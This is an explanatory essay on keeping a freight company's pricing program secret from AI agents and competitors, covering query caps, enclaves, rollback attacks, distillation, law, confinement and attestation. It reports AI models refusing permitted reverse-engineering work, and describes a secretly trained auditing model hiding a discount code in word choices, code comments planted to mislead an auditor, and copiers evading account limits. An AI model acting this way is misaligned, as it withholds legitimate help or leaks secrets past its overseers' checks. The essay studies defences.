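Withholding documentation has a similar drawback, because customers need to know the zones and the units of weight. A competitor can also open an account and receive whatever customers receive.

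### Keeping valuable logic out of the callable program

The company could remove the discount check from the quoting program. The program would accept any customer code and quote the full price, and the billing department would deduct the discount from the invoice. Testing a guess would then require paying for a shipment, but honest customers would no longer see their discounted price when comparing quotes.

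It could also run the routing method on its own server each night and give the quoting program only the finished routes. This protects the method even from a model that reads the whole program, because the program doesn't contain it. But the routes can't respond to a road that closes in the morning. Nothing similar works for the tariff table, because customers ask for the prices themselves.

### Enforcing a cap on the customer's machine

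A company can cap requests on its own server without an enclave, because customers can't reach the database where it counts them. If the software runs on a machine the customer holds, the customer could edit an ordinary program to remove the cap. An enclave with encrypted loading prevents this.

A daily cap also needs a trustworthy clock. Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rollbaccine* that the host may supply the time. If it does, a customer could move the date forward after every 100 quotes. A fixed total, such as 1,000 quotes per licence, needs no clock. But the program must still keep its count across restarts, and an enclave loses its memory when it stops. According to *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026), enclaves therefore store such data outside themselves, encrypted with a key that depends on the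 enclave's measurement and the device.

The customer controls that storage, which makes a rollback attack possible:

1. The program saves an encrypted file recording that the customer has used no quotes.
2. The customer copies the file.
3. The model requests 1,000 quotes, and the program updates the file.
4. The customer stops the enclave and puts the old copy back.
5. The program restarts, decrypts the old file and finds 1,000 quotes still available.

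Encryption doesn't help, because the old file is genuine. Chu and colleagues describe the same attack on a program that allows ten guesses at a PIN. After the restart, the program can't distinguish the attack from an ordinary crash.

The usual defence is a monotonic counter, which *CRISP* (2024) describes as a counter that can go up but can't go down or return to zero. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) explains how existing systems combine one with the saved file. In the freight program, it would work like this:

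1. Before answering a request, the program raises the hardware counter, say from 57 to 58.
2. It saves the number of quotes used, together with the version number 58, in the encrypted file.
3. It releases the quote.
4. After a restart, it compares the file's version number with the hardware counter. An old file has a lower number, so the program refuses to continue.

If the program released the quote before updating the count, the customer could cut the power in between and keep the count unchanged. But a power failure between the first two steps leaves the counter at 58 and the file at 57, just as a rollback would. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) notes that tolerating such crashes takes complex schemes. The freight program could avoid the problem by using the hardware counter as its record of quotes used. There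 would then be no file to replace, and the customer would lose at most one quote in a crash.

Suitable counters are hard to find. Intel provided them for SGX on some processors, but *CRISP* reports that they were impractical because they were slow and had limits on use. It reports similar problems with the counters in Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs), separate security chips found in many computers.

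A counter also doesn't stop a customer from running several copies of the program at once. SGX cannot limit how many copies run on one machine, according to *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (2026). If the freight program reads the counter only when it starts, a customer could start 50 copies while the counter is at zero and get 50,000 quotes instead of 1,000. To prevent this, all the copies must share one counter and increase it before every quote.

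Several machines can also keep track of one another's latest state. With *ROTE* (2017), an attacker can defeat this protection only by resetting every participating machine to its initial state. A customer who owns all the machines can do that, so the freight company would need to control at least one of them.

Keeping the count on the company's server may be simpler. The server could grant each running enclave permission for 100 quotes at a time, and the enclave would hold that permission only in memory. A restart would erase any unused quotes and could not restore used ones, and each copy of the program would need its own permission. Customers would need a network connection occasionally and could lose up to 100 quotes in a crash.

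### Programs that run a fixed number of times

*One-Time Programs* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2008) defines a stricter version of this idea, a program that a user can run on only one input of their choice, learning essentially nothing about the program beyond the result. A k-time program allows k runs. Software alone can't enforce these limits, because the user can copy the program before running it and run the copy later.

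Goldwasser and colleagues therefore add a very simple device called a one-time memory. It holds two keys, releases whichever one the user asks for and never releases the other. For one freight quote, the method works as follows:

1. The company converts the pricing program into a circuit of logic gates and gives every wire two random keys, one standing for 0 and one for 1.
2. It encrypts each gate so that one key from each incoming wire unlocks only the correct key for the outgoing wire.
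3. It stores the two keys for each input bit in a one-time memory.
4. The customer takes one key from each memory, according to the shipment details.
5. The customer uses those keys to work through the circuit on an ordinary computer and obtains the quote.

The customer can't try a second shipment because they can't get the other keys. A request with a 3-bit zone, a 15-bit weight and a 40-bit customer code needs 58 one-time memories, one for each bit. A hundred quotes would take 100 encrypted circuits and 5,800 memories.

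Goldwasser and colleagues also considered a secure processor with a counter that limits the number of runs, which is close to what an enclave offers. They rejected it as too complex and too exposed to side channels. A one-time memory never reads the key the user didn't choose, so it stays secure even if an attacker observes every bit it reads. Attacks on enclaves since then support their concern, but their device has had little practical success. According to a 2022 blog post, also called *One-Time Programs*, its author knew of nobody who had built the hardware for actual use.

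*One-Time Programs made Practical* (Zhao, Choi and colleagues, 2019) uses existing Intel processors and a TPM instead. Its example is a genetic test that a company sells on a device costing less than $500. The device runs the test in 34 seconds and will not run it again. It marks the test as used before starting, so a customer whose device crashes halfway gets no result.

*Query-Limited RAM Programs and their Applications* (Liu, Raizes and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing trusted hardware with quantum states, which nobody can copy. The user could run the program locally for a fixed number of steps. The security proof relies on an idealized oracle, and the paper leaves a construction without one to future work.

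Even a perfect k-time program limits only the number of runs. A customer with 160 runs can still get the tariff table, and customers can share their results.

### Pooled accounts and probing that looks normal

Companies that sell access to AI models also have to worry about customers copying the models by querying them. Researchers were studying this problem by 2016, when Florian Tramèr and colleagues published *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*.

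A simple model shows why the detail in each answer matters. Logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no predictions, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability *p*:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + … + *w*<sub>n</sub>*x*<sub>n</sub> + *b*

Each exact probability gives the caller one equation with *n* + 1 unknowns, so for a model with 20 inputs, 21 well-chosen queries reveal all the weights and the constant *b*. If the service returns only "yes" or "no", the caller can search for 20 points where the answer changes. At perhaps 15 queries per point, a close copy of the yes-or-no decisions takes about 300 queries, so hiding the probability slows copying but doesn't prevent it.

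Large language models are too complex for this method, but a competitor can train its own model on their outputs, which is called distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI developers of distilling Claude models without permission. It reports over 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 13 million by MiniMax, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in all.

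That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account. With a cap of 100 a day, the average account could have made that many within a week. But usage varied widely. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, so each must have made thousands of exchanges, and a cap would have forced Moonshot to open more accounts or take longer.

The following table shows what the same number of accounts would do to the freight company's cap of 100 quotes a day.

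| Secret | Quotes needed | One account | 24,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tariff table, weight bands known | 160 | Second day | First day |
| Discount code of five capital letters | 5.9 million on average | 163 years | 2.5 days |
| Random 40-bit discount code | 550 billion on average | 15 million years | 627 years |

The company could make accounts harder to open, for example by requiring business registration and a deposit, but that would deter small customers who want a single quote. It could also look for signs that accounts are linked. Anthropic found accounts with shared payment methods and synchronized traffic, and says it detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training.

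But each request may look harmless on its own. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt for careful data analysis, which becomes suspicious only when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. One proxy service, which resells access to AI models, ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

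These figures come from a company with a commercial interest in the dispute, and Fortune (2026) reported them as allegations. They are also weak evidence of how many queries it takes to copy ordinary software, because a language model's answers are much longer and more varied than an output such as a price. They are better evidence of how copiers get around limits on individual accounts.

Collecting the freight company's tariff table would be harder to detect than distillation, which stands out because of its enormous volume of queries. Eight accounts could get the whole table with 20 quotes each, spread over a month of real bookings. A strict detector would also flag honest customers, such as a shipper who requests prices for every zone while deciding where to build a warehouse. Guessing the discount code, however, would be easy to spot because it would produce millions of wrong codes.

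An enclave can make detection harder. If the program runs offline on customers' machines, the company has no central log of queries to compare. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the owner can't see users' inputs, so any detector would have to run inside the enclave.

### Refusals by the model's developer

An AI company can also stop its model from helping to reconstruct software. Koebler (2026) reports in *Reverse Engineer Anything* that some users of Claude and OpenAI's Codex were refused or had their accounts restricted when they tried to decompile software or modify their own devices. Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, replied that the blocks on Codex were mostly accidental and that OpenAI doesn't prohibit reverse engineering.

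Walled Culture's *As predicted, it's happening* quotes a report about a developer who couldn't use Claude Opus 5.5 to check his own software, so he continued with an older Claude model. Both Koebler and Walled Culture expect users to move to open-weight models, which people can run on their own computers without a company's account checks. These refusals also mainly concern the study of code and devices, so they probably wouldn't apply to an agent requesting freight quotes, which looks like ordinary shopping.

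### Law and contract

The freight company could rely on the courts instead. *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* (Mandel, Grimmelmann and colleagues, 2026) argues that the law has depended on reverse engineering being difficult. It examines five areas of US law: trade secrets, copyright, the ban on circumventing digital locks, computer hacking and contract.

Trade secret law generally lets a competitor work out a secret from a product it obtained lawfully. In practice, many secrets survived because few competitors would spend months on the work. If an AI agent can do that work in an afternoon, permission to study a product comes close to permission to copy it. Willison (2026) makes a similar point about home devices, which programmers could always reverse-engineer but seldom found worth the effort.

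Mandel and colleagues support their claim with results from SRE-Bench and cases in which people used AI agents to reverse-engineer products. An AI-written review on the website Pith objects that this evidence is thin. One person needed months and several models, and another had to work on a physical debugging port. SRE-Bench tests binary analysis, not opening a sealed device or getting past its readout protection. AI may therefore help experts a great deal without letting beginners do the same work.

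That objection is weaker for the freight program, which has no casing to open, and a competitor can hire experts. Another objection is that some legal rules never depended on how hard a program is to reproduce. For example, the CJEU ruled in *SAS Institute v WPL* that copyright doesn't protect a program's functions, but copying the program's code without permission can infringe copyright. Easier cloning makes disputes more frequent, but it doesn't by itself change which acts are lawful.

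AI complicates the clean-room defence because a model may have seen the original program's code in training. Guadamuz asked Claude Opus 5.5 about its abilities and got the reply that it can't always tell whether its code resembles code from its training. The possibility that a model saw the code in training wouldn't help the freight company, since its code is private.

Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) summarizes a US appeals court ruling as meaning that an AI agent can't violate hacking law but its user might. The user's possible liability matters most when someone breaks into a system, and less when a customer requests quotes that the company chose to offer.

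The company can add its own rules by contract, such as one account per business and no use of quotes to build a competing service. European law limits such terms. In the SAS case, the CJEU also held that a software owner can't use a licence to stop a lawful licensee from studying how the program works while using it as the licence allows. Contracts are hard to enforce against copiers who hide their identity or operate abroad. Anthropic says its terms prohibited what the three developers did, but they still made more than 16 million exchanges.

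## What a model that has read the code can carry out of the enclave

Limits on queries don't help in a shared enclave, where the model reads the program. A buyer might want a model to value the freight program, and an insurer might want one to audit its code for security flaws. A model can't do either job without understanding the program, so the owner can only try to keep what the model learns from leaving the enclave.

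### Learning and retaining

A language model holds information in its weights and its context. The weights are the billions of numbers that training produces, and they don't change while the model answers requests. The context is the text the model is working on, including its instructions, the files it has opened and whatever it has written so far. When a model reads the freight program, the 16,000 lines go only into its context.

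The model can then explain the routing method in detail, but only while that context exists. If the enclave deletes the context and starts a new session with the same weights, the model retains nothing about the program. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, contrast this with human negotiators, whose memories nobody can selectively erase.

What the model learned can outlast the session in several ways. The model can put it in an answer. The software that runs the model may log it, or keep the processed context to speed up later requests. An agent may save notes for its next session. Someone may also train a model on a record of the session, which, unlike the other routes, changes the weights.

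Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a security firm's review of Apple's cloud AI service, argues that Apple's promise to retain nothing may hold while the service only answers requests, but couldn't hold if Apple used the service for training. *IOValve* (Lee, Drean and colleagues, 2025) proposes a sandbox for large jobs such as training language models on confidential data. A sandbox can confine the training software, but the trained weights may still contain some of the data, so the data's owner would have to control the weights too.

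### Blocking every route except the answer

An owner who lets a model read the program needs to block each of these routes.

| Route | Countermeasure |
|---|---|
| Changes to the model | Keep the weights in read-only memory and allow no training |
| Files, caches and saved notes | Provide no permanent storage |
| Network connections and requests to the operating system | Block them before the model sees the code |
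| Data left in memory | Erase it when the session ends |
| The answer | Filter its format and length |

Keeping a model from leaking code it has read is Lampson's confinement problem, with the model as the untrusted program. Separate software therefore has to enforce the rules, because telling the model to keep the code secret isn't enough.

Hunt, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Ryoan*, built an early system of this kind on Intel's SGX. It lets people send private data to a service whose software they don't trust. Each enclave contains a trusted sandbox, and the service's program runs inside the sandbox:

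1. The program starts up and loads whatever files it needs, with normal access to the network.
2. The private data arrives, and the sandbox cuts off the program's access to the operating system. The program can still use temporary files, which the sandbox keeps in the enclave's memory.
3. The program processes the data once.
4. The sandbox pads or cuts the output to a length that depends only on the size of the input.
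5. The sandbox restores the program's memory to its state before the data arrived.

Restoring the memory is much faster than restarting. One test program, a virus scanner, took about 24 seconds to load its database but only about an eighth of a second to check an email. Restoring its memory took less than 10 milliseconds.

Ryoan slowed image recognition by 27 per cent, email filtering by 48 per cent, translation by 91 per cent and a health-prediction service by 419 per cent. The health service slowed most because each request needed only about a millisecond of work, so fixed overhead took up most of the running time. These figures are partly estimates, since Ryoan needed processor features that Intel hadn't yet released, and Hunt and colleagues simulated their effect on speed.

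The test programs were also tiny by current standards. *Erebor* (Zhang, Priolkar and colleagues, 2025) applies similar rules to a confidential virtual machine and includes a language model among its tests. A small monitor takes over the most sensitive operations from the virtual machine's operating system. Once a client's data arrives, the monitor shuts down the sandboxed program if it attempts an ordinary system call. The monitor also pads the output and overwrites the sandbox's memory with zeros when the session ends.

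Erebor keeps the model's weights in memory that several sandboxes can read but none can change. The model therefore can't store information in its weights. The machine also needs only one copy of them, so eight sandboxes running a version of Llama 2 needed about 8 gigabytes of memory instead of 36.

Erebor slowed the test programs by 4.5 to 13.2 per cent, averaging 8.1 per cent. The language model slowed the most, and its start-up preparation took 53 per cent longer. An owner could easily accept these delays for an audit. But Erebor supports only ordinary processors, while the most capable models run on GPUs.

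Neither system blocks every hidden signal. A program can reveal information by varying how long it takes or how it uses the processor's shared parts. Zhang and colleagues leave such signals out of scope, and Hunt and colleagues still allow a program one timing signal per request. Making every request take the same time would remove that signal, but every request would then take as long as the slowest.

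### Statelessness in a commercial service

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a stateless service for requests too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. Apple writes the software and publishes it for outside researchers to inspect, so the service doesn't have to confine a stranger's program.

The software deletes a user's data after returning the response and periodically replaces the memory areas that handle that data, in case any remains. Each server encrypts its working disk with a random key that it discards at every restart, so anything left on the disk becomes unreadable. The servers have no remote login, and nobody can add code while a server is running. They also have no general-purpose logging, and only measurements that Apple has specified and reviewed in advance can leave.

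In 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, using NVIDIA GPUs and Intel TDX. According to *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the service still requires computation to be stateless, and it runs the model software only for a short time before replacing it. Apple also says it doesn't rely on confidential computing alone to guard against people with privileged access to the machines. The service is good evidence that a company can run large models without keeping users' data, although the description of how well it works is Apple's own.

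Apple's service, Ryoan and Erebor all normally return the answer to the person who supplied the private data. If the freight company audits its own program this way, the report can safely include the entire routing method. That isn't safe when the report goes to a buyer or an insurer, and padding doesn't help because it hides only the report's length.

Ryoan has a way to protect a secret from the person who receives the answer. In the health example, the genetics company 23andMe wants to hide from its users how it turns their health data into inputs for a prediction program. Ryoan marks anything derived from that secret, and only the company's code can remove the mark, so that code checks each result before the user sees it. The freight company could supply a similar check for audit reports, but a trade secret is much harder to recognize in free text than in a short list of predictions.

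### How much an answer can carry

The owner can instead limit how much information the answer contains. A deterministic process with N distinguishable outputs reveals at most log<sub>2</sub> N bits about a secret, however clever the model is. This limit comes from quantitative information flow, a branch of computer science that measures leaks in bits.

Such a process sorts all the possible secrets into N groups, and the recipient learns only which group contains the real one. Suppose p(x) is the probability that the secret is x. Without seeing the output, the recipient's best guess is right with probability max p(x). After seeing output y, the recipient guesses the likeliest secret in that group. The overall chance of a correct guess is then

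Σ<sub>y</sub> max<sub>x in group y</sub> p(x) ≤ N × max p(x)

because the sum has N terms and none is larger than max p(x). The output therefore improves the recipient's chance by a factor of at most N, which is log<sub>2</sub> N bits.

A blind guess at the 40-bit discount code has one chance in 2<sup>40</sup> of being right. A yes-or-no answer has two possible outputs, so it can at best double that chance, to one in 2<sup>39</sup>. After 40 such answers, the recipient may know the code.

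N counts every outcome the recipient can tell apart, including by the answer's length, its timing or a refusal to answer. In an example from Hunt and colleagues, a program that can finish at one of eight set times can leak three bits. If it also answers yes or no, there are 16 possible outcomes and the limit is four bits.

Each answer in a series can add to the number of bits the model carries out. A thousand yes-or-no answers have 2<sup>1,000</sup> possible combinations, so they carry at most 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes. At 35 bytes a line, the freight program's 16,000 lines take up 560 kilobytes, which is 4,480 times what those answers can carry. Even compressed to a tenth of its size, the program would be 448 times that limit.

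The limit protects the full text of a program well, but the most valuable parts can be very small. The table below assumes that prices are whole dollars below $1,024, that the mountain-road figure is a whole percentage below 128, and that the specification has 1,500 words of six bytes each.

| Secret | Size | Yes-or-no answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage added to mountain roads | 7 bits | 7 |
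| Discount code | 40 bits | 40 |
| Tariff table of 160 prices | 200 bytes | 1,600 |
| Three-page specification | 9 kilobytes | 72,000 |
| Full source code | 560 kilobytes | 4.48 million |

A thousand answers could therefore carry the discount code 25 times. Storing only a hash of the code wouldn't prevent the code from leaking, because a typical 32-byte hash also fits into 125 bytes and is enough to find the code.

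Whether the answers reveal the code depends on who chooses the questions and the model. A buyer who can ask anything can ask whether the first bit of the code is a 1, then the second, and so on. If the parties fix the questions in advance, an honest model will use its answers only for the audit, but a model that the buyer has secretly trained could still ignore the questions and spell out the code in its answers.

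Repeating a session can also add to the leak, because language models usually generate text partly at random. A deterministic process would give the same answer to the same question about the same code, so repeating the question would reveal nothing new. Hunt and colleagues warn that a malicious program with access to randomness could leak a different bit each time it processes the same data, and eventually leak all of it. The freight company should therefore set a single limit across all sessions, and keep the count where restarting the enclave can't reset it.

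### A model limited to yes or no

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a model as a neutral third party, in an arrangement called a trusted capable model environment. The parties agree on a model, a prompt, the permitted inputs and the permitted outputs, and the environment prevents the model from keeping anything afterwards.

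One of their examples resembles the freight company's audit. A regulator wants to know whether a business stores private data safely, but the business doesn't want to reveal its code. The model reads the code and may answer only "YES" or "NO". Each answer reveals at most one bit, provided nothing else about the session leaks information. A separate enclave can check that the output matches the permitted format, so this limit doesn't depend on the model following its instructions.

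The model's answer might still be wrong. Shumailov and colleagues accept that their own approach gives weaker guarantees than cryptographic methods for joint computation, which come with proofs. A question in ordinary language may have no exact mathematical meaning, in which case nobody can prove that the model answered it correctly.

Shumailov and colleagues also tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on a task with exact answers. The model had to check whether a network was coloured with three colours so that no two connected points matched. It was right on 35 per cent of a thousand random networks and recognized 14 per cent of the valid colourings. That model is long out of date, so these results are weak evidence about current models. They also noticed that models wrote correct code for checking the colouring more often than they checked it correctly themselves, which suggests letting the model write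 a checking program and running that program in its own enclave.

Manipulation is harder to rule out. Shumailov and colleagues expect such environments to use models with public weights, because otherwise the parties can't fully check what is running. But public weights also let an attacker experiment with inputs that mislead the model. The freight company could write comments in its code that make the model overlook a flaw, and test them on its own copy of the model before the audit.

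Hardware was another obstacle in 2025. According to Shumailov and colleagues, NVIDIA's H100 and H200 GPUs neither kept data in their memory confidential nor ensured that a session left nothing behind, so operators had to isolate the machines and take burdensome steps such as turning the power off and on. GPU memory protection on NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips deals with the first problem but doesn't by itself solve the second. Shumailov and colleagues also expect side channels to remain a risk.

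*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) develops a similar idea. Its system runs generative models in enclaves, adds protection for sensitive inputs and lets several parties verify the computation more efficiently.

### Agents that negotiate a sale

The agents in *NDAI Agreements* judge an invention and also negotiate its sale. The seller's agent shows the invention to the buyer's agent inside the enclave, and the two bargain over a price. If both accept, the enclave releases the invention to the buyer and the payment to the seller. If either refuses, the enclave deletes the session, and the buyer learns only that there was no deal.

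The paper assumes that the agents split the gain from the sale equally. If the seller could earn a fraction α of the invention's value without the buyer, the price is (1 + α)/2 of that value. Suppose the freight company's routing method is worth $1 million with the buyer's investment and $600,000 without it. The sale then creates a gain of $400,000, and the price is $800,000.

Letting the buyer's agent read the whole invention, rather than proving selected facts about it, allows the agent to check things the buyer didn't think to ask about. *NDAI Agreements* gives the example of a buyer who expects a forklift, asks only whether the invention can lift 10,000 pounds on little petrol, and ends up with an elephant.

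Selected facts can also be valuable on their own. The paper's example is the Manhattan Project, where news of a controlled nuclear chain reaction would have helped rival programmes avoid dead ends. Similarly, a competitor who learned that the freight program finds its routes with a tenth of the usual computing would know that such a method exists. The agents avoid this by releasing nothing when a sale fails, but an audit can't do that because it has to release some information.

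Agents make mistakes, so *NDAI Agreements* gives the buyer's agent a spending limit and lets the seller's agent reject low offers. In one calculation, the seller receives 60 per cent of the value, and the most valuable possible invention is worth 1. The buyer stops gaining on average once payment errors reach 0.4 without a spending limit, or 0.6 with one. The calculation assumes that errors don't grow with the invention's complexity, an assumption that may be wrong for a program of 16,000 lines.

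The paper also accepts that someone may break into an enclave. It proposes dividing the secret among enclaves from different providers, so that k of them would have to collude to recover it. Suppose each break-in has a probability p of being detected and every colluder pays a penalty C if anyone is caught. Collusion doesn't pay as long as the secret's value is at most

k × C × (1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>) / (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

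With three providers, a $1 million penalty and a 50 per cent chance of detecting each break-in, the arrangement protects a secret worth up to $21 million. If the chance of detection is 10 per cent, this limit falls to about $1.1 million. The limit therefore depends heavily on a probability that is hard to estimate. Dividing the secret protects it mainly in storage, because a model may need the whole program in one enclave to read it.

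The seller's agent also has to decide whether the enclave is safe enough to reveal the invention there. Bottazzi and Park tested ten models as sellers, with ten inventions and 2,000 runs in all. Another model scored how much each seller revealed, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything.

| What the seller's agent was told | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It is not in an enclave | 0.303 |
| It is in an enclave | 0.445 |
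| It is in an enclave, and attestation succeeded | 0.468 |
| It is in an enclave, and attestation failed | 0.091 |

All ten models revealed less after a failed attestation, but they reacted differently to a successful one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 revealed 170 per cent more than it did after the unsupported claim, while GPT-4o revealed 71 per cent less. The unsupported claim alone raised average disclosure by 47 per cent, so a dishonest buyer could get more information by making it.

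None of the models ran in an enclave, and the attestation results were invented. This doesn't weaken the test much, because a model gets information about its surroundings only from its context. Newer models may also evaluate the evidence better than those Bottazzi and Park tested in March 2026. Either way, the freight company doesn't have to rely on the model's evaluation, because encrypted loading withholds the program unless the attestation passes.

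### Audit reports and clean rooms

An audit usually has to report more than a yes or no. The people who fix a flaw need to know where it is, what triggers it and how serious it is, and a buyer wants reasons for a valuation. A ten-page report with 500 words a page is about 30 kilobytes, more than three times the size of the specification in the table above.

A competitor may need only a specification to rebuild a program. In clean-room engineering, one team studies a program and describes what it does, and a second team writes a new program from the description without seeing the original code, so that the company can show that none of it was copied. A model inside the enclave can do the first team's work, and a model outside can do the second's. The enclave stops the code from leaving, but the first model's report can still include the description.

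The sentence "Count mountain roads as 12 per cent longer" is only about 40 bytes long, and the surcharge on 777-kilogram shipments can also be described in one sentence. A model that has read the code can therefore carry out, in a few dozen bytes, the kind of rare exception that is hardest to find with queries.

The minimum length of a specification depends on the program. If the company negotiated each of the 160 prices separately, the specification has to list them all, and a program with thousands of exceptions needs a long description. MirrorCode and ProgramBench don't show how short a specification can be, because their agents could run the original program as well as read its documentation. A buyer who can also use the freight company's quoting service is in an even better position than those agents, because the buyer can learn the routing method from the report and use quotes to get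 the prices and find mistakes in the clone.

Removing the secret parts from the report is difficult because an explanation of a flaw often has to describe the code around it. Suppose the model finds that the program adds 12 per cent to mountain roads before checking for negative distances. If the report omits the mountain-road adjustment, the programmers may not know which calculation to fix, but including it reveals the method.

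A filter can also miss a hidden message. If a report has 40 places where either of two wordings would work, a dishonest model can encode the discount code in its choices. The freight company could read the report before releasing it and see nothing wrong.

The company can reduce both risks by producing two reports. The full one goes only to the company, which already knows the code. The insurer gets a form that the model fills in by choosing only from fixed lists, for example 200 types of flaw, four levels of severity and 64 parts of the program. Each entry has 51,200 possible values, or about 15.6 bits, so 20 entries carry at most about 39 bytes.

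Those 39 bytes are far too few to hold a specification, but three false entries could still carry the discount code. The company can replace the real codes and prices with dummy values before the audit, since the model doesn't need them to find flaws. It can't replace the routing method if the model has to assess it, and the 12 per cent figure takes only seven bits. A buyer could accept a score from 1 to 10, which carries 3.3 bits, but would have to trust the model's judgement without seeing its reasons.

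## What attestation can prove about a model's access, and what it cannot

Limits on quotes and audit reports protect the freight company only if they are enforced, often on a machine that someone else controls. Attestation, the processor's signed statement of what an enclave loaded, can give the company evidence that the limits are in force.

### The roles in attestation

*RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the usual vocabulary for attestation. It is a reference document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. An attester produces evidence, a set of claims about its own state, such as its measurement and firmware version. A verifier compares the evidence with reference values, the values it expects from approved software. A relying party uses the verifier's result to make a decision.

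| Role | In the freight example |
|---|---|
| Attester | The enclave on the customer's server |
| Verifier | The freight company's key server, when it checks the evidence |
| Relying party | The same key server, when it decides whether to release the key |
| Endorser, which vouches for the hardware | The chip maker |
| Reference value provider | The freight company, which compiled the approved loader |

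Birkholz and colleagues describe one use that is very close to the freight company's. A manufacturer wants to hide a machine-learning model from the customers who buy its devices, so its server releases the model, or the key to an encrypted copy, only to a device that passes attestation.

### Releasing the freight program's key

Suppose the customer's server has an AMD processor, and the customer already holds the encrypted program and the public loader that will decrypt it. The exchange could work like this:

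1. Before delivery, the company works out the measurement that the loader should produce and stores it as the reference value.
2. The customer starts the loader in an enclave. The loader creates a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt messages to it, and a private key that stays in the enclave.
3. The company's server sends the loader a nonce, a random number that the server uses only once.
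4. The loader hashes the nonce together with its public key and passes the hash to the processor. The processor puts it in an attestation report, next to the measurement and the firmware version.
5. The processor signs the report with a key derived from secrets unique to that chip. The loader sends the report and its public key to the company.
6. The server checks the signature against AMD's certificates. It then checks the nonce, public key, measurement, firmware version and debug setting.
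7. If everything matches, the server encrypts the program's decryption key with the loader's public key and sends it. Otherwise it sends nothing.

If a customer changes the loader to save the decrypted program to disk, the measurement also changes, and the server refuses to send the key. An approved report from last month fails because it contains an old nonce. The customer could forward a fresh report from a genuine enclave, but only that enclave could read the key the server sends back.

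AMD's and Intel's attestation reports both have a 64-byte field for data such as this hash, according to *SoK* (Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues, 2025), a study of confidential virtual machines in public clouds.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

In 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open specification for a similar exchange. It lets an AI developer deliver encrypted model weights to a customer's hardware and release the key only to approved software.

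The manifest is a file that identifies the weights and lists the approved measurements and the required hardware evidence. The developer and a custodian, who runs the key-release service, both sign it. The service sends the enclave a single-use challenge, checks the evidence it returns and encrypts the key for that enclave. If the policy requires a GPU, the service also checks evidence from the GPU.

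The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* describes a public demonstration in which a program requests a key twice. The first request reports an approved measurement and succeeds. The second reports a different measurement, and the service refuses it because that measurement isn't in the manifest. The demonstration uses synthetic evidence and a placeholder key, with no enclave or model weights, so it shows that the decision rule works but doesn't test the hardware.

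The specification also comes with 91 automated checks. These use synthetic certificates too and skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). OPAQUE says it has separately run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel servers in commercial clouds.

Permission under the manifest expires unless the enclave renews it. If the freight company required hourly renewal, a customer who lost permission could keep using the program for up to an hour. After that, the software in the enclave should stop and erase its key. The Agentic AI Foundation cautions that the Python reference code can't by itself prove that the key is gone from memory.

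### What a measurement identifies

A measurement can cover less than its users expect. Eisoldt and colleagues explain that on AMD's SEV-SNP it typically includes only the virtual firmware, the first code that runs. Someone could change the operating system or its files without affecting the measurement. A method called measured direct boot partly fixes this by putting hashes of the operating system's kernel, its initial files and its startup options into the firmware before the machine starts. Intel's TDX has four additional registers where software can record measurements during and after startup.

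An owner can extend this chain to the model. When a model audits the freight program, the firmware can measure the operating system, which can measure the loader. The loader can hash the weights file, the model's instructions and the output filter before it starts the model. If all the hashes match, the freight company knows that the agreed filter is in place and that the enclave loaded the exact model the parties agreed on, not a version the buyer has secretly trained to leak the discount code.

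Each link in the chain needs its own check. *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) describes an audit that found nine recurring kinds of failure across six enclave systems for running AI models. In some cases, verification could succeed with the wrong model, or without anyone having checked the settings that control how the model generates text. In others, there was no evidence that the processor and the GPU had worked on the same request.

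WhatsApp's Private Inference, which uses enclaves for tasks such as summarizing messages, had similar weaknesses before its launch. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports several vulnerabilities that undermined the system's privacy. Meta, which developed the system, has patched all of them. The audit concludes that any input the measurement leaves out can become a vulnerability.

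### Claims that need a proof or a test

A measurement identifies the program that handles a request, but it doesn't show whether that program keeps a log. Establishing that requires reviewing the code or proving how it behaves.

Kang describes a proof of this kind, called Bastion, for llama2.c, a simple program that runs Llama 2 models. The proof shows that the compiled program can't create, change or delete files, and that it can write output only to one private channel. It holds for any weights in the supported format, so nobody has to repeat it for each version of the model. If an enclave attests that it is running this compiled program, a customer has much stronger evidence than a privacy policy can give.

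The proof doesn't restrict what the program sends through the permitted channel. A model that had read the freight program could still send a description of the routing method through it. So far, proofs of this kind have covered only fairly small systems. Kang's other design, Verity, verifies runs of Qwen3-0.6B, a model with about 0.6 billion parameters.

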